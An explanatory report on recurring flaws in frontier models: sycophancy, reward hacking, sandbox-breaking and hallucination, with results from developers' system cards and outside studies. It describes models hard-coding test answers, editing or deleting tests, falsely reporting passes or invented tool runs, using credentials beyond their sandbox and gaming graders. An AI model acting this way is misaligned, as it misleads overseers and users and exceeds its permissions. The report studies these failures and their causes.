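OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance. The card's alignment tests focus on other matters, such as whether the model respects restrictions and whether it misreports its own work. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because its tests and graders change. Astra's improvement therefore can't be added to GPT-5's to get a total fall in sycophancy since GPT-4o.

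### Sycophancy across developers in 2026

Independent tests show the problem is still common. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a model for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the user believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. In another, the user assumed a stereotype was true. The team recorded a collapse when the model endorsed the user's belief as generally true.

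| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-belief figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model failed to give the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own result. A person checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88.

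Lack of knowledge explains few of the collapses. When a model's reasoning was readable, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed collapses. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply didn't contain one. This looks more like a learned habit of giving in than a gap in pretraining.

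The team also tested three versions of the small open model Olmo3-7b. In the stereotype conversations, the base model collapsed 8% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 44%, and the reasoning version 62%. Tang and colleagues advise against comparing the base model's rate with the others because it often gave repetitive replies that didn't engage with the user. That may explain its low rate, so the higher rates in the other versions don't necessarily mean that post-training creates sycophancy.

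Successive models have not become steadily less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend in models released since 2024. Among Google's models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a mean sycophancy score of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically reliable but small, and it did not continue in Gemini 3.0, whose score was not distinguishable from Gemini 2.0's.

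*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Claude Opus 5 at 1.77 and Opus 5.5 at 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each score averages about 4,000 automated investigations, but the published figures lack margins of error. None of these tests measures quite the same thing as OpenAI's. Listing arguments that favour a user's plan, giving in after 20 rounds of pressure and offering unprompted praise are different behaviours, and a developer could reduce one without reducing the others.

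*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models which defer less to users also tend to revise their answers less when they receive good information. Training that lowers a model's sycophancy score may therefore partly teach it stubbornness, so developers need to test whether it still changes its answers when it should.

### Where inheritance could still matter

The best-supported explanation for the April surge in sycophancy is a change in post-training. The surge appeared when OpenAI used new rewards and data on an unchanged base model, and OpenAI had a plausible account of how those rewards favoured agreement. The Llama experiment produced a smaller effect of the same kind by changing only the rewards. GPT-5 is evidence that post-training can also remove much of an established flaw when the developer measures it and rewards its absence. New post-training without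 such a target had left GPT-4o sycophantic, and in April 2025 it made the model more so.

No one has tested whether GPT-4o inherited the milder sycophancy it showed both before and after the update. It could have learned some of this from older models' example answers, and filtering those answers might not have prevented it. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy, under both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and concludes that no training-stage fix is yet established. Only retraining GPT-4o with a different teacher would show how much it inherited.

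## Why has reward hacking recurred since Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

User ratings can reward flattery because people often like it. A model can also learn to pass programming tests without solving the problem, although tests look like a safer reward because a program either passes or fails.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes reward hacked when writing code. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the model occasionally wrote code that simply returned the values the tests expected, which programmers call hard-coding or special-casing, or edited the tests to match its code's output. It usually cheated only after several general solutions had failed, particularly when the tests contradicted one another, and it often labelled the cheat in a code comment.

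Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, gives an example of reward hacking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task was to write a function that calculates integrals, and Anthropic had planted an error in the fourth test, which expected 0.152621 instead of the correct answer, about 0.8427. The model wrote a correct solution, could not work out why it failed the fourth test, and added code that recognised all four test inputs and returned the expected numbers. It then reported that all tests passed. In another run, the model added a special case for the faulty test even though the prompt told it not to hard-code anything and to report any incorrect test.

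Anthropic's user testing did not reveal the behavior, which was rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found it by running automated classifiers on training transcripts, and attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The company made partial fixes before launch.

### How passing tests can teach cheating

Reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking without a flawed teacher. The developer gives the model a problem and some tests, lets it write and revise code, and rewards it if the code passes. But tests check only a few inputs. If the task is to square numbers and the tests use 2, 3 and 10, a program that only stores the answers 4, 9 and 100 will pass.

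The model has to try the shortcut at least once before training can reinforce it. It probably will eventually, because pretraining text includes a lot of human code, some with hard-coded values and disabled tests.

On an easy problem the shortcut gains little, because honest attempts pass too and earn the same reward. On a hard problem it can be the only thing that works. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, seven honest ones fail, and one passes by hard-coding the answers. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group, the cheating attempt receives

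$$A = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

and each honest failure receives about −0.38. In general, a single success among $n$ attempts receives $\sqrt{n-1}$, so the update favours a success more strongly when it is rarer. Anthropic may use a different formula, but any method that favours higher-scoring attempts would push in the same direction.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if the model writes three honest solutions, sees them fail and then adds a special case, training makes that entire sequence more likely. This fits Anthropic's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated mostly after repeated failures.

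Tasks with faulty tests are the worst case, because no honest attempt can pass. A model that reports the fault earns nothing, while one that cheats earns the full reward. The developer can add a detector and a penalty. If the detector catches a share $q$ of cheats and each one caught costs $k$, the average reward for cheating is

$$(1 - q) - qk$$

With a penalty of 1, cheating still earns more reward than an honest report unless the detector catches at least half of the cheats. A penalty can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Google reported this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), after a training run accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. Removing the faulty task, or rewarding the model for reporting the fault, is safer.

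MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested part of this explanation at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacks, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to hack, and then misbehaved in other ways too. A summary of the work, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reports that Anthropic had used the same tasks to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment shows that training on these tasks could lead a model that already knew about reward hacks to use them regularly, but not that a model would discover the hacks unaided, because the researchers supplied that knowledge.

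### Hacking rates up to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic reported that hard-coding fell in the next generation of models, by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4 compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, repeats the comparison with revised tests and two newer models.

Anthropic tests for reward hacking in three settings. The hack-prone tasks are difficult coding problems on which older Claude models tended to cheat. A classifier checks the solutions for cheating, and for some problems Anthropic also runs hidden tests with altered inputs, which a hard-coded solution fails. The impossible tasks contain a planted obstacle, such as a faulty test or missing software, so the model should give up and explain why. Anthropic runs these with and without an explicit instruction not to hard-code. It also measures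 hacking in part of its actual training material.

| | Hack-prone tasks, classifier | Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, told not to hack | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 41% | 85% | 85% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 5% | 70% | 28% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 6% | 85% | 30% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% | 10% |
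| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% | 2% |

All five models took the same tests, but their rates are not comparable with those in the earlier card, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 44% on the hack-prone tasks and Claude Opus 4's 51% on the impossible tasks. Anthropic had since added problems to the hack-prone set and stopped running the impossible tasks inside Claude Code, its coding tool, parts of which had discouraged hacking. Scoring errors can also distort the rates. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4 hacked in 5% of impossible tasks when told not to, then found an error and corrected the figure to 19%.

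Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, the reward hacking rate fell from 54% to 2% on training tasks but only from 85% to 53% on impossible ones. Hacking should fall most on the training tasks because Anthropic had been repairing them, while there is still no honest way to pass an impossible task.

Results on the hack-prone tasks probably overstate the progress. Anthropic selected these tasks because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, had cheated on them. A newer model would probably do better on tasks where its predecessors had cheated, even if it cheated just as often overall. The impossible tasks don't have this problem, because Anthropic designed them so that no model could solve them.

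Some of the improvement also comes from models following instructions better. Telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet not to hack made no difference, while the same instruction cut Sonnet 4's hacking rate on impossible tasks from 70% to 28%. That reduction only helps programmers who know to add the instruction. Not every release improved on the last, since Opus 4.1 hacked more often than Opus 4 when given the instruction.

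The form of cheating also changed. Sonnet 4.5 hard-coded much less often. Its more common hacks included working around a bug instead of fixing it and writing tests that checked a stand-in for the program instead of the program itself. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its evaluations target blatant hacks, so the low rates may not include some subtler ones.

### Models released in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reports that the model behaved well overall but took more risky actions without permission when operating a computer. Anthropic also introduced a new version of the impossible coding tasks, run with tools similar to Claude Code's. The system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview reports that this model hacked less on these tasks than any earlier Claude model, whether or not it was told not to.

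The card gives the rates in a chart, and *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the card, lists the values. These include results from a second test, which asked the model to do an impossible task on a computer desktop, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. The model hacked the test if it invented an email and forwarded it instead of correctly telling the user that the original didn't exist.

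| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding tasks, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible desktop tasks | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible desktop tasks, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview still hacked in 37.5% of the impossible coding tasks. That rate can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 53%, because the software around the tasks had changed again. Within the newer test, there was a modest improvement of 7.5 points without an instruction.

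Anthropic used an older Claude model to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would give it a shortcut, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. It sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying fault, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had edited such tests.

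Mythos Preview also used two hacks that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models, according to *Reward Hacking*. In one evaluation, it had to make a training program run faster. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the work there, so the program appeared faster without any real improvement. In another, it found the data the grader would use to test a forecasting model and trained the model on that data. *Reward Hacking* reports that Anthropic excluded invalid runs from the final scores.

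Later models have a mixed record on related behaviour. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on overall alignment and found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions as it took them. Claude Opus 5 then achieved Anthropic's best results so far on its automated behavioural audit, but the audit covers many kinds of misconduct, so the results don't show how often Opus 5 cheats on tests.

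### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

The sharpest recent change between generations is in a fault related to reward hacking. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar rate to Mythos 5.2, at 3.3%.

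Breaking out of a sandbox and reward hacking are different problems, so a fall in one doesn't establish a fall in the other. A model that hard-codes a test's answers fakes the result but stays within its permissions. Using a password from outside the sandbox exceeds those permissions, though the model may be doing exactly the work the user wanted. Both problems can come from training that rewards finishing a task and puts too little weight on how it is done, and Mythos Preview's unauthorised downloads were an example of both.

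In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic discussed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for all these evaluations. In a later update, Anthropic described renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their software and scoring) that encouraged such behaviour. Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and the timing suggests that this work contributed to the fall in reward hacking, although Anthropic was also expanding its alignment training in the same period.

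The result may not fully carry over to ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic thinks makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model breaks the rules less when it suspects a test, its true rate could be higher than 3.1%, though this probably doesn't explain all of such a large fall from 39%. Mythos 5 also reasoned about being graded quite often, so its own measured rate may have been too low.

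### Reward hacking at other companies

OpenAI's models developed the same fault at about the same time. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, about 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was only 0.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of them, o3 had to write a faster program, but instead it searched the grader's memory for the correct answer the grader had already calculated, and returned that.

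Claude Opus 4 did something similar. In an example from Anthropic, the model had to pass a test that wrongly expected an error. It wrote code that inspected the call stack to see whether that test was running, and raised the error only if it was. OpenAI and Anthropic have not reported using a common teacher. Both trained their models with reinforcement learning, and both models had learned from large amounts of public code, so similar training could have led them to similar tricks. The evidence that the tricks arose independently would be stronger if the companies' data were entirely separate, but chatbot answers spread across the web and could have entered both companies' data.

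More recently, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software faults, under a standard setup and a stricter one. Scores under the standard setup reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of the tests under the standard setup and 82.0% under the stricter one. Cursor concluded that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more than older ones, but OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller gaps between the two setups and didn't show the same increase. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

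This does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's falling rates, because the two measure different things. Most of Anthropic's tests check for faked solutions, whereas Cursor's gap depends on how much a model gains from finding a real solution that someone else wrote. A more capable model may gain more because it searches better, even if it is no more likely to search. Anthropic's training may also have reduced only the hacks the company tests for.

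### Did later models inherit the habit?

The original surge in reward hacking is hard to attribute to an older model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked markedly more than its predecessor, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could not have inherited the whole habit from that model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model with an extended thinking mode, which Anthropic trained through reinforcement learning. More training of this kind would have given the model more chances to learn shortcuts.

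Anthropic's account of the later improvement also suggests that reward hacking recurred because of the training recipe. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic made its training environments harder to exploit, aligned the instructions with what the reward signal measured, and made that signal more robust. It also improved its monitoring and trained human reviewers to spot hacks. Anthropic attributes most of the further reduction in Sonnet 4.5 to continued work on environments and rewards, together with monitoring. It made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

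Anthropic's tests show that it reused at least some tasks. It took the tests' original hack-prone problems from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training material, then added problems from the same source that Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had cheated on. Successive models therefore had the same kinds of opportunities to cheat, which could have produced the same fault in each.

Newer models could also plausibly inherit reward hacking from older ones through their training data. Anthropic says its training data, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, includes data it generated internally, but doesn't specify whether this includes older models' solutions to coding tasks. If it does, selecting the solutions that pass their tests could raise the share that cheat. Suppose an old model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems, of which 50 pass honestly and 100 pass by cheating. Two-thirds of the passing solutions are then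 cheats. A classifier that catches 80 of the 100 cheats would still leave 20 among the remaining 70 solutions, or 29%.

Reading the old model's reasoning might not reveal all of its reward hacking. In a separate test, Anthropic put clues to the answers in multiple-choice questions and checked whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using them. When the clue was an exploitable flaw in the grading, the reasoning never mentioned it as the cause of the answer. Even a filter that removed every attempt containing cheating might not be enough. In an experiment Forethought cites, a student model picked up a tendency to cheat from attempts that contained no cheating.

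Inheritance is also possible given Google DeepMind's results, in which Gemini cheated about as much before reinforcement learning as after it. If the same is true of Claude, some of its hacking could come from the example answers it was trained on.

As with GPT-5, the retention ratio puts a rough upper limit on how much later models could have inherited. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taught Sonnet 4.5, the student could have kept at most 2/54 (about 4%) of the teacher's hacking on training tasks and 53/85 (62%) on impossible tasks. For sandbox-breaking, Mythos 5.2 could have kept at most 8% of Mythos 5's rate. Inheritance therefore matters little where the behavior has almost disappeared, but it could account for much of the hacking on impossible tasks. The training recipe could also account for much of it, if training still rewards passing tests that can't be passed without cheating.

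Evidence from Mythos Preview favours the recipe as the explanation. Anthropic compared the finished model with its base model and found that cheating on tasks had increased more during post-training than any other misbehaviour it examined. According to *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic traced at least some of these effects to specific training data that reinforced related behaviour. Pretraining is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But post-training data can include old models' answers as well as new tasks, so these findings don't rule out a teacher as the source.

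The two causes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a new model tries a particular cheat once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts then has about a 0.8% chance of including the cheat, so training can rarely reward it. If examples from an older model have raised the rate to one in 20, the chance is about 34%. A small inherited tendency could then grow quickly under reinforcement learning, and most of the finished model's hacking would appear to come from the rewards.

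The shared training recipe is the better-supported explanation for the recurrence because it accounts for both the surge in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the new hacks in later models. Repairing the tasks should also reduce inheritance, since the next model will have fewer cheats to copy if the old one cheats less.

Fixes for reward hacking can stop working as models become more capable. A test that was secure against Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not be secure against a model that can find the grader's data or move work outside the timed part of a program. Hacks can therefore return when a developer trains a stronger model with a recipe that had stopped producing them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

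## Why did o3 hallucinate more than the model before it?

Models learn to cheat on programming tests partly because a shortcut can earn the same reward as an honest solution. Factual questions have a similar weakness, since a lucky guess earns the same mark as knowing the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. It got more facts right than o1, the reasoning model before it, but also made many more false claims.

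### The PersonQA results

In the system card for o3, OpenAI (2025) reported results on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, a smaller model. The card also covers SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions on varied subjects.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
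| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

The first two columns are OpenAI's figures, and the other two are calculated from them. The rates appear to be shares of all questions, although the card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the rates covered only attempted answers, right and wrong answers would add up to 100% for every model, and on PersonQA they don't.

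OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, which increased the number of both accurate and false claims. The effect was minor on SimpleQA and stronger on PersonQA, where o3 answered 92% of questions and o1 only 63%. A smaller share of o3's answers were right, as one would expect if it guessed more. Per hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did about as well as o1 on the questions both models answered, only 41% of its extra answers were right.

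Guessing is easier to see in the questions a model failed to answer correctly. On PersonQA, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% of these (16 out of 53) and declined the rest, while o3 gave a wrong answer to 80% (33 out of 41). o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, but it was much less likely to decline when it didn't have the right answer.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models have less knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. But OpenAI did not know why o3 hallucinated more than o1, and called for more research.

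### Why inheritance explains little of the rise

OpenAI has not said whether o1 taught o3. If it did, and o3 had copied it perfectly, o3's hallucination rate would have been 16%, but it was 33%. The retention ratio would be at least 33/16, about twice the value for complete inheritance, so at least 17 of the 33 percentage points need another explanation.

A worse teacher could explain why o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor. GPT-4o is an obvious candidate, but it is an unlikely source of o3's trouble with facts about people because it did much better than o3 on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies of notable people. With web search turned off, about 24% of o3's claims were false, compared with about 6% of GPT-4o's, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o could still be a source of some errors, since it did slightly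 worse than o3 on SimpleQA.

Example answers from an older model can also encourage guessing even when every answer is correct. Suppose a developer gives o1 a hundred questions like those in PersonQA and keeps only its correct answers. This removes the 16 wrong answers, but also the 37 cases in which o1 declined to answer. The student is then trained on 47 confident answers and no examples of admitting ignorance. Here the filter causes the flaw, so a more honest teacher wouldn't help.

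Another risk is that the teacher knows more than the student. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. One plausible reason is that the model learns to state things it has no basis for knowing. A small student could pick up this habit from a larger teacher even if all the teacher's answers were true.

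### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucination begins in pretraining and survives because of how developers score models afterwards.

A base model learns patterns, and some facts don't follow any. Spelling follows rules that appear millions of times in the training text, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. The team proves that a base model which matches the statistics of its training text will make errors on such facts, even if the text contains no errors. They estimate the minimum error rate from the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

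Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

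The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers and state the charge in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, and zero from saying "I don't know". The expression is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

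With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula. If a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. If the chance is 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same average score.

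The same penalty would reverse the ranking of o1 and o3 on PersonQA. On a hundred questions, o3 scores 59 points and o1 scores 47 if wrong answers carry no penalty. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, o3's 33 wrong answers bring its score down to 59 − 99 = −40, and o1's 16 bring its score down to 47 − 48 = −1. The two models tie at a threshold of about 41%, and o1 scores higher at any threshold above that. OpenAI had not told either model about a penalty, and both might have answered differently if it had.

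Reinforcement learning with this scoring can train a model to guess. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an obscure birthday. One guess is right, five are wrong, and two attempts say "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, DeepSeek's formula gives the lucky guess about +2.65, as it did the lone cheat among eight coding attempts. The other seven attempts get −0.38 each, so training discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as answering wrongly. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the lucky guess gets +1.68, each admission of ignorance +1.07 and each wrong guess −0.76. The six guesses now total less than zero, and training pushes the model towards admitting ignorance.

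### Does this explain o3?

Kalai and colleagues did not study o3's training, and benchmarks are not training rewards. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the research, OpenAI acknowledges that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence developers, who prefer training methods that raise scores. The direct cause would have to be a similar scoring rule in the training itself. Training often uses right-or-wrong rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1, but OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for o3.

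OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, yet o1 declined to answer 37% of PersonQA questions. An incentive that both models shared cannot by itself explain the difference between them. More training with that incentive could explain it, as could a different mix of tasks. In either case, a shared recipe would have produced more of the flaw as OpenAI used it more heavily.

GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, provides some support. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This kind of training can therefore make a model's confidence less reliable, although GPT-4's training differed from o3's.

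Reasoning also prevents some hallucinations. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model, spells the word out and counts correctly. Reasoning can solve a counting problem, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. This may be why reasoning models can improve at mathematics while becoming less reliable on obscure facts.

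### Invented actions

o3 also made false claims about its own work. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tested an early version of the model and described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it supplied a large number and said it had checked by computer that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a mistake in copying. In another it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

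Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Errors from pretraining and a tendency to please users could affect any of these models, so they don't explain the difference. Transluce's main hypothesis was outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. A model that is never rewarded for admitting that a task is impossible may learn to bluff. Pretending to run code might even help the model solve some training problems, and the reward would then reinforce the pretence.

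The lab also suggested a cause unrelated to rewards. OpenAI's system discards a reasoning model's private reasoning after each reply. If a user then asks how the model got its answer, the model no longer has access to that reasoning and may make up an explanation.

Transluce could not test these hypotheses without access to OpenAI's training. But OpenAI gave a similar explanation for deception in general in the GPT-5 system card. It wrote that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. The same incentive could explain o3's reward hacking.

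### What changed with GPT-5

OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5, which replaced o3 in August 2025, to admit failure. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Some coding tasks lacked network access, some search tools returned errors, and some questions referred to an image that OpenAI had removed.

The training worked best on the kinds of failure it had targeted. In tests of similar situations, deceptive answers fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with GPT-5 on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% with missing images. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, where o3 correctly declined 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%.

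OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to browse the web more effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, but did not describe the rewards it used to reduce hallucination. The results below come from the system card and its charts, including *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| | Web search | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
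|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, typical ChatGPT prompts | on | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error, typical ChatGPT prompts | on | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| False claims, biographies (FActScore) | on | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| False claims, biographies (FActScore) | off | 24.2% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers, SimpleQA | off | 46% | 40% |

GPT-5 hallucinated much less than o3 in longer answers, with or without web search. Its answers to typical ChatGPT prompts contained an average of 7.2 correct claims, compared with o3's 7.7, so it did not achieve this by saying much less. An AI grader produced these figures. People agreed with its verdicts on the ChatGPT prompts 75% of the time, and o3 itself graded the biographies.

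On SimpleQA the full-sized model barely improved. It declined only about 5% of the questions, and when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 89% of the time (40 out of 45). The smaller reasoning model changed far more, declining 52% of questions compared with 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini. Its error rate fell from 75% to 26%. Its accuracy also fell slightly, from 24% to 22%, so it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Better knowledge therefore cannot explain the drop in errors. Post-training had apparently made the model much less likely to guess.

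These results also bear on inheritance, because an OpenAI researcher said that o3 helped write training material for GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 inherited all its remaining errors from o3, it kept at most 35% of o3's rate of false claims on typical ChatGPT prompts and 15% on biographies without search. On SimpleQA the limit is 87%, so GPT-5 could have inherited much more there. OpenAI has not said what o3's material contained or whether it included factual answers, so knowing that o3 contributed is little help in tracing where GPT-5's remaining guesses came from.

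The cards don't show whether GPT-5 reversed the original rise on PersonQA, because GPT-5's hallucination results don't include that test. On SimpleQA, o3's error rate was 51% in its own card and 46% in GPT-5's, which used a later version of o3. Comparing GPT-5's 40% with the older figure would nearly double the apparent improvement.

Web search makes a larger difference. GPT-5's error rate on biographies was almost four times as high without it. An outside researcher quoted by HumanProgress found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, though it fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o did. Search can hide a model's tendency to guess, which reappears when the search fails.

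### From GPT-5.1 to the GPT-6 series

Hallucination did not fall with every later release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's error rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% after an October 2025 update. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, gives false-claim rates of 1.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of answers with at least one major error also rose and then fell, from 7.3% to 8.8% to 5.8%.

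Only comparisons within each card are safe, so these figures can't be added to the August series, even though both sets of prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. Between the two cards, GPT-5's reported rate of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its rate of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the test or the model version must account for at least some of that.

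Guessing remained common on short factual questions. Aigazine reports in a separate article that GPT-5.4 got about half the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate was nearly 89%, which is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining. This is about the same as GPT-5's 89% on SimpleQA, although the questions differ.

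By 2026 OpenAI was using another test, made up of ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Like Anthropic's hack-prone coding tasks, this test probably makes new models look better than they are. Its error rates are also much higher than those in normal use.

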